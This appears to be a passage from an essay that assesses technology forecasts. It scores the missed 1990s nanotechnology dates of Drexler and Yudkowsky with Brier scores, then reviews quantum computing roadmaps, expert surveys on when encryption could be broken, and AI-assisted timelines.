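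Tests on Helios support this answer. The smallest code used 13 qubits, which have 8,192 amplitudes, and the largest used 73, which have about 10²². The largest code had an error rate about a hundred times lower than the smallest. Dyakonov could object that the states in these tests were simple enough for an ordinary computer to track, and IBM's harder states came from a calculation that discarded the runs with detected errors.

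A long calculation with many T gates and full error correction would be a better test of both men's objections. Pappalardo and colleagues propose solving a 512-bit problem from an older form of encryption, a much easier task than breaking RSA-2048. It takes 208 logical qubits and about 5 million Toffoli gates per attempt, and on their cat qubits it would need about 6,700 physical qubits and 21 minutes. Ordinary computers can already solve this problem, but anyone could check the quantum computer's answer with a simple calculation.

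## What forecasters predicted and how they fared

In the 1990s Drexler and Yudkowsky both published predictions of when nanotechnology would arrive. Those dates have passed, and nobody has built an assembler. Both men were guessing how quickly human researchers would succeed, but the 1998 claim was about minds smarter than ours, so the missed dates don't settle whether it was right.

### Dates for nanotechnology

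In 1993 *Wired* magazine asked 100 people its editors considered leaders in high technology to contribute to a list of "techno-wonders". Drexler's contribution is in Elon University's archive of old predictions. He thought trends in miniaturization pointed to "remarkable results around 2015". He expected devices to shrink to the size of molecules, which would let a million 1993 supercomputers fit in a pocket.

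The fastest supercomputer of mid-1993 did about 60 billion calculations a second on the standard test. A million such machines would have been nearly twice as fast as the best supercomputer of 2015, which filled a large hall. A good phone of 2015 could perhaps match one of the 1993 machines, so Drexler's prediction was too high by a factor of very roughly a million.

By 1995 *Wired* was quoting Drexler as expecting nanotechnology in 2015. Yudkowsky reports this in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he adjusted the experts' guesses for newer developments. He then estimated a 65 percent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2007 and 2015, and a 95 percent chance between 2002 and 2020. His midpoint was 2012, which he moved to "2010, or earlier" after reports of breakthroughs and large investments.

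He called these dates "Current Rate No Singularity", assuming that research would continue at its current pace and that nobody would create a smarter-than-human mind first. No such mind appeared by 2020, so it is fair to judge the forecast by what human researchers achieved.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. The table assumes that Yudkowsky split the probability outside each of his ranges evenly between earlier and later dates.

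| Nanotechnology by | Yudkowsky's probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2015 | 82.5% | 0.68 |
| 2020 | 97.5% | 0.95 |

These scores all come from one mistake, so they should count as one failure rather than three. Someone who had said 10 percent for 2020 would have scored 0.01. Yudkowsky's midpoint was close to what Drexler expected, but his range was far too narrow. He had a poor basis for 95 percent confidence, since he says in the same document that he can't find an explanation of the stages nanotechnology would go through, or of how long the software for each stage would take to develop. If the investments were the American government's, they also misled him, because by Rintamaki's account almost all of that money went to other kinds of nanotechnology.

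Yudkowsky had made a more alarming forecast on a transhumanist mailing list in March 1999, which Den Otter (1999) quotes in full in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. His "most realistic estimate" for a war fought with nanotechnology was before 2015, and the earliest date he gave was 2003. He also gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it", an estimate of its overall chances rather than of the risk from nanotechnology alone.

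In the same message, he put the most realistic date for AI to surpass humans at 2020. He therefore expected human researchers to develop nanotechnology first, and he wanted to build AI by 2010, or preferably 2005, to get ahead of them. "We can't count on finishing by 2005," he wrote in the plan. "We also can't count on delaying until 2020." He was looking for a deadline as much as a best guess, and he had reason to use an early date because he was planning for a danger and also seeking volunteers and money for an AI project. Den Otter replied that Yudkowsky was overestimating the danger of nanotechnology and underestimating that of superintelligence, which is closer to what Yudkowsky later came to think.

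Kurzweil's dates have slipped too. In 2005 he expected medical robots to arrive in the 2020s, but he now forecasts them for the 2030s. Measured to the middle of each decade, their predicted arrival was 20 years away in 2005 and 11 years away in 2024. If the date keeps slipping at that rate, they will arrive in the late 2040s.

Later writers on molecular machines have given fewer dates that anyone can check. In 2007 the research organisation Battelle and the Foresight Institute published a roadmap for "productive nanosystems", molecular-scale systems that make atomically precise products under programmed control. Nobody has designed and built one from scratch in the 19 years since. But the roadmap was a plan that depended on people doing the work, and few researchers have pursued its end goal.

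*Nanotechnology's Spring*, a Works in Progress essay on the ideas of the nanotechnology advocate J. Storrs Hall, gives a timeline of "a decade or two" if the work is pursued with proper urgency. That forecast is hard to score because supporters can always blame a delay on a lack of urgency. In their 2024 review, Shvydun and colleagues extrapolate from today's DNA devices and small electronics over the next few decades. They give no date for an assembler and treat self-replicating machines as speculation. They thank Drexler for a conversation that persuaded them to change the direction of their project.

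### Company roadmaps for quantum computers

Quantum computing companies publish targets for particular years, so outsiders can check whether they were met. In 2020 IBM announced that it would build chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023. It unveiled all three on time. In 2022 it added a target of more than 4,000 qubits by 2025, which it missed. The chip it unveiled in late 2025 had 120 qubits, according to *The Quantum Hardware Race & Q-Day*, an educational website.

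The smaller chip wasn't necessarily a step backwards, because a few accurate qubits can be more useful than many poor ones. But a company can meet its targets for years and then change what it is aiming for, as IBM did. IBM now aims to build a fault-tolerant machine, one that corrects its errors as it computes, by 2029. That goal is much harder to reach than a number of qubits, and it will be easier to dispute whether IBM has reached it.

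Google missed its best-known early target in quantum computing by nearly two years. In 2017 its researchers hoped to run a calculation beyond any ordinary computer by the end of that year, but they did not announce one until October 2019.

Quantum computing companies' roadmaps are most informative about the next year or two, because the company has already designed the chip and may have started making it. Beyond that, they mainly show what the company wants investors and customers to expect. Companies also choose which targets to publish, so a good record of meeting targets for qubit numbers doesn't show that they can predict when the machines will be useful.

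### What 26 experts expect

For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to break widely used encryption. The experts' average estimate was 28 to 49 percent within ten years and 51 to 70 percent within 15. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies risks to the financial industry, has published the survey every year since 2019.

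Each expert picks a range of probabilities. Marin Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*, gives enough individual answers to reconstruct their spread for the ten-year horizon.

| Chance within ten years | Experts |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 7 |
| 5 to 30% | 6 |
| 30 to 70% | 7 |
| Over 70% | 6 |

Averaging the bottom of each range gives 28 percent, and averaging the top gives 49 percent. The gap between the two averages comes from the width of the ranges and understates how much the experts disagree. About a quarter of them think such a machine is very unlikely within ten years, and about a quarter think it is likely.

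They agree more about the longer term. Of the 26, 24 gave at least an even chance within 20 years, and nearly half chose "extremely likely", meaning more than 99 percent. Those who chose it were even more confident than Yudkowsky was about nanotechnology by 2020. They have better evidence than he had, because small quantum computers already exist and can correct some of their errors, but 99 percent leaves very little room for an unexpected obstacle.

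The figures have risen quickly. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) surveyed 32 experts, whose answers averaged between 19 and 34 percent for the ten-year horizon. Ivezic warns that with so few people, two or three changed answers could produce a headline-making change. This seems overstated for the latest rise, which was 15 points in the upper average. Moving one expert from "5 to 30 percent" to "30 to 70 percent" raises that average by only 1.5 points, so the rise would take about ten such moves. But the panel also changed, and some of the rise may reflect who answered. If the two panels were separate random samples, chance alone would typically shift the upper average by about nine points.

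The increase also looks smaller for a fixed calendar year, because ten years from the 2019 survey was 2029, while ten years from the 2025 survey is 2035. According to Ivezic, experts surveyed from 2019 to 2021 gave higher estimates for the mid-2030s than those in the latest survey. Estimates fell in 2022 and 2023, which Mosca and Piani attribute to the pandemic and tighter investment, and have since partly recovered.

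The survey's definition also requires the machine to factor a 2,048-bit number within 24 hours. Gidney's 2025 design and the less demanding ones of 2026 would all take longer, so they would break the encryption without meeting that definition.

The panel includes strong experts such as Peter Shor and Daniel Gottesman, a leading theorist of error correction. Twelve of the 26 work in Europe, nine in North America, three in Asia and two in Oceania. None is based in China, which the panel considers the country most likely to challenge North America's lead. Ivezic also complains that few respondents work for the companies building error-corrected machines. Of the 22 who answered a question about secret research, most thought such research could shift the date by two years or more. If a government built such a machine in secret, the forecast could come true without anyone being able to score it.

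The people who run the survey also have a commercial interest in it. Michele Mosca is the chief executive of evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum computers, a role disclosed in the Global Risk Institute's full 2024 report. The experts supply the answers, and Mosca and Piani publish how they calculate the averages, so this interest doesn't mean the answers are wrong. But the firm chooses the question and how to present the results, and its customers have more reason to buy if the danger seems close. Ivezic runs a consulting firm in the same business and recommends his own method of tracking the danger instead.

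The survey has almost no track record so far. Its ten-year forecasts start to come due in 2029, and only the earliest five-year forecasts have expired. Those are little help in judging the experts' accuracy, because an expert who said 1 percent and one who said 10 percent both look right when the predicted event doesn't happen. In an early edition, the Global Risk Institute wrote that experts generally accept they "still do not know" when such machines will exist.

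### Earlier dates from consultants and security firms

In *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely*, Forrester, which sells advice to companies, predicts a code-breaking machine by 2030. Project Eleven (2026), which works on protecting digital currencies from quantum computers, gives 2033 as its main estimate, with 2030 as the optimistic case and 2042 as the pessimistic one. In *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, Shaw argues that people have focused on the wrong kind of encryption. He thinks elliptic-curve encryption, which protects much internet traffic and most digital currencies, will be broken well before the RSA encryption in the survey.

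Much of the disagreement about dates comes from different assumptions about how fast machines will gain qubits and how fast the number needed to break encryption will fall. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) says the best machines have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and that breaking the encryption used by Bitcoin would take at least 500,000. That is about 420 times the higher figure, or nearly nine doublings. The number needed has also been falling. Between Gidney's 2019 and 2025 estimates for RSA, it halved about every 17 months.

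| Assumption | Machine big enough |
|---|---|
| Qubits double every two years, requirement stays the same | 2044 |
| Qubits double every year, requirement stays the same | 2035 |
| Qubits double every year, requirement keeps halving every 17 months | 2031 |

These simple assumptions produce almost the same range as Project Eleven's. None of them is safe, because algorithms can't keep improving at that rate forever and the largest machines have hardly grown since 2023. The calculation also leaves out qubit quality.

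It is still sensible to plan to replace an encryption system by an early date, because being five years late could expose everything it protects, while being five years early wastes some money. Spies can also copy encrypted messages now and read them later. These risks justify preparing for a quantum computer that can break the encryption by 2030, but they don't make that date more likely, and the same problem applied to Yudkowsky's nanotechnology deadline.

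### Forecasts that assume advanced AI

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, has two endings. In the one where developers slow down to make their AI safe, quantum computers, fusion power and cures for many diseases arrive in 2029, after AI has become far more capable than people.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they aimed for accuracy but were describing one of many possible futures. They wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking ["what would happen next"]. They mention the quantum computers only in passing and don't explain how the AI solves the engineering problems. The scenario therefore shows that they consider the date plausible, but adds little evidence for it. IBM is also aiming for 2029 with human engineers, so a useful quantum computer that year wouldn't by itself show that advanced AI had made it possible.

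In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse include atomically precise manufacturing among the technologies that very fast progress might produce, but they don't give a year for nanotechnology. They describe one possible route through biology, in which researchers learn to engineer the cell's protein-building machinery and then make versions less and less like anything in nature.

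Their other forecasts still imply a rough date. They think AI will probably match the research effort of all human scientists within two decades, and that a century of progress in the following decade is "more likely than not". If human researchers would need less than a century to build a molecular factory, and nanotechnology sped up as much as the average field, the factory would arrive by about 2055. Nanotechnology may well speed up less than that if the work depends heavily on slow experiments. Nobody can score this forecast yet, because AI doesn't match the combined research effort of human scientists.

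If the dates of the 1990s were missed because hardly anyone worked on assemblers, the misses show little about what a large AI workforce could do. If they were missed because the work was much harder than Drexler and Yudkowsky realized, the same mistake could affect forecasts about AI, which also depend on how much work remains.

In 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to take human researchers 13 years. If it would really take them 65, an AI that made research ten times as fast would need six and a half years instead of about 16 months, and one that made it a thousand times as fast would need 24 days instead of five. The error would therefore matter a great deal if Amodei is right about how much AI can speed up research, but much less if Yudkowsky is. Yudkowsky's view depends on whether a mind could speed up research a thousandfold when some of the work consists of waiting for experiments.
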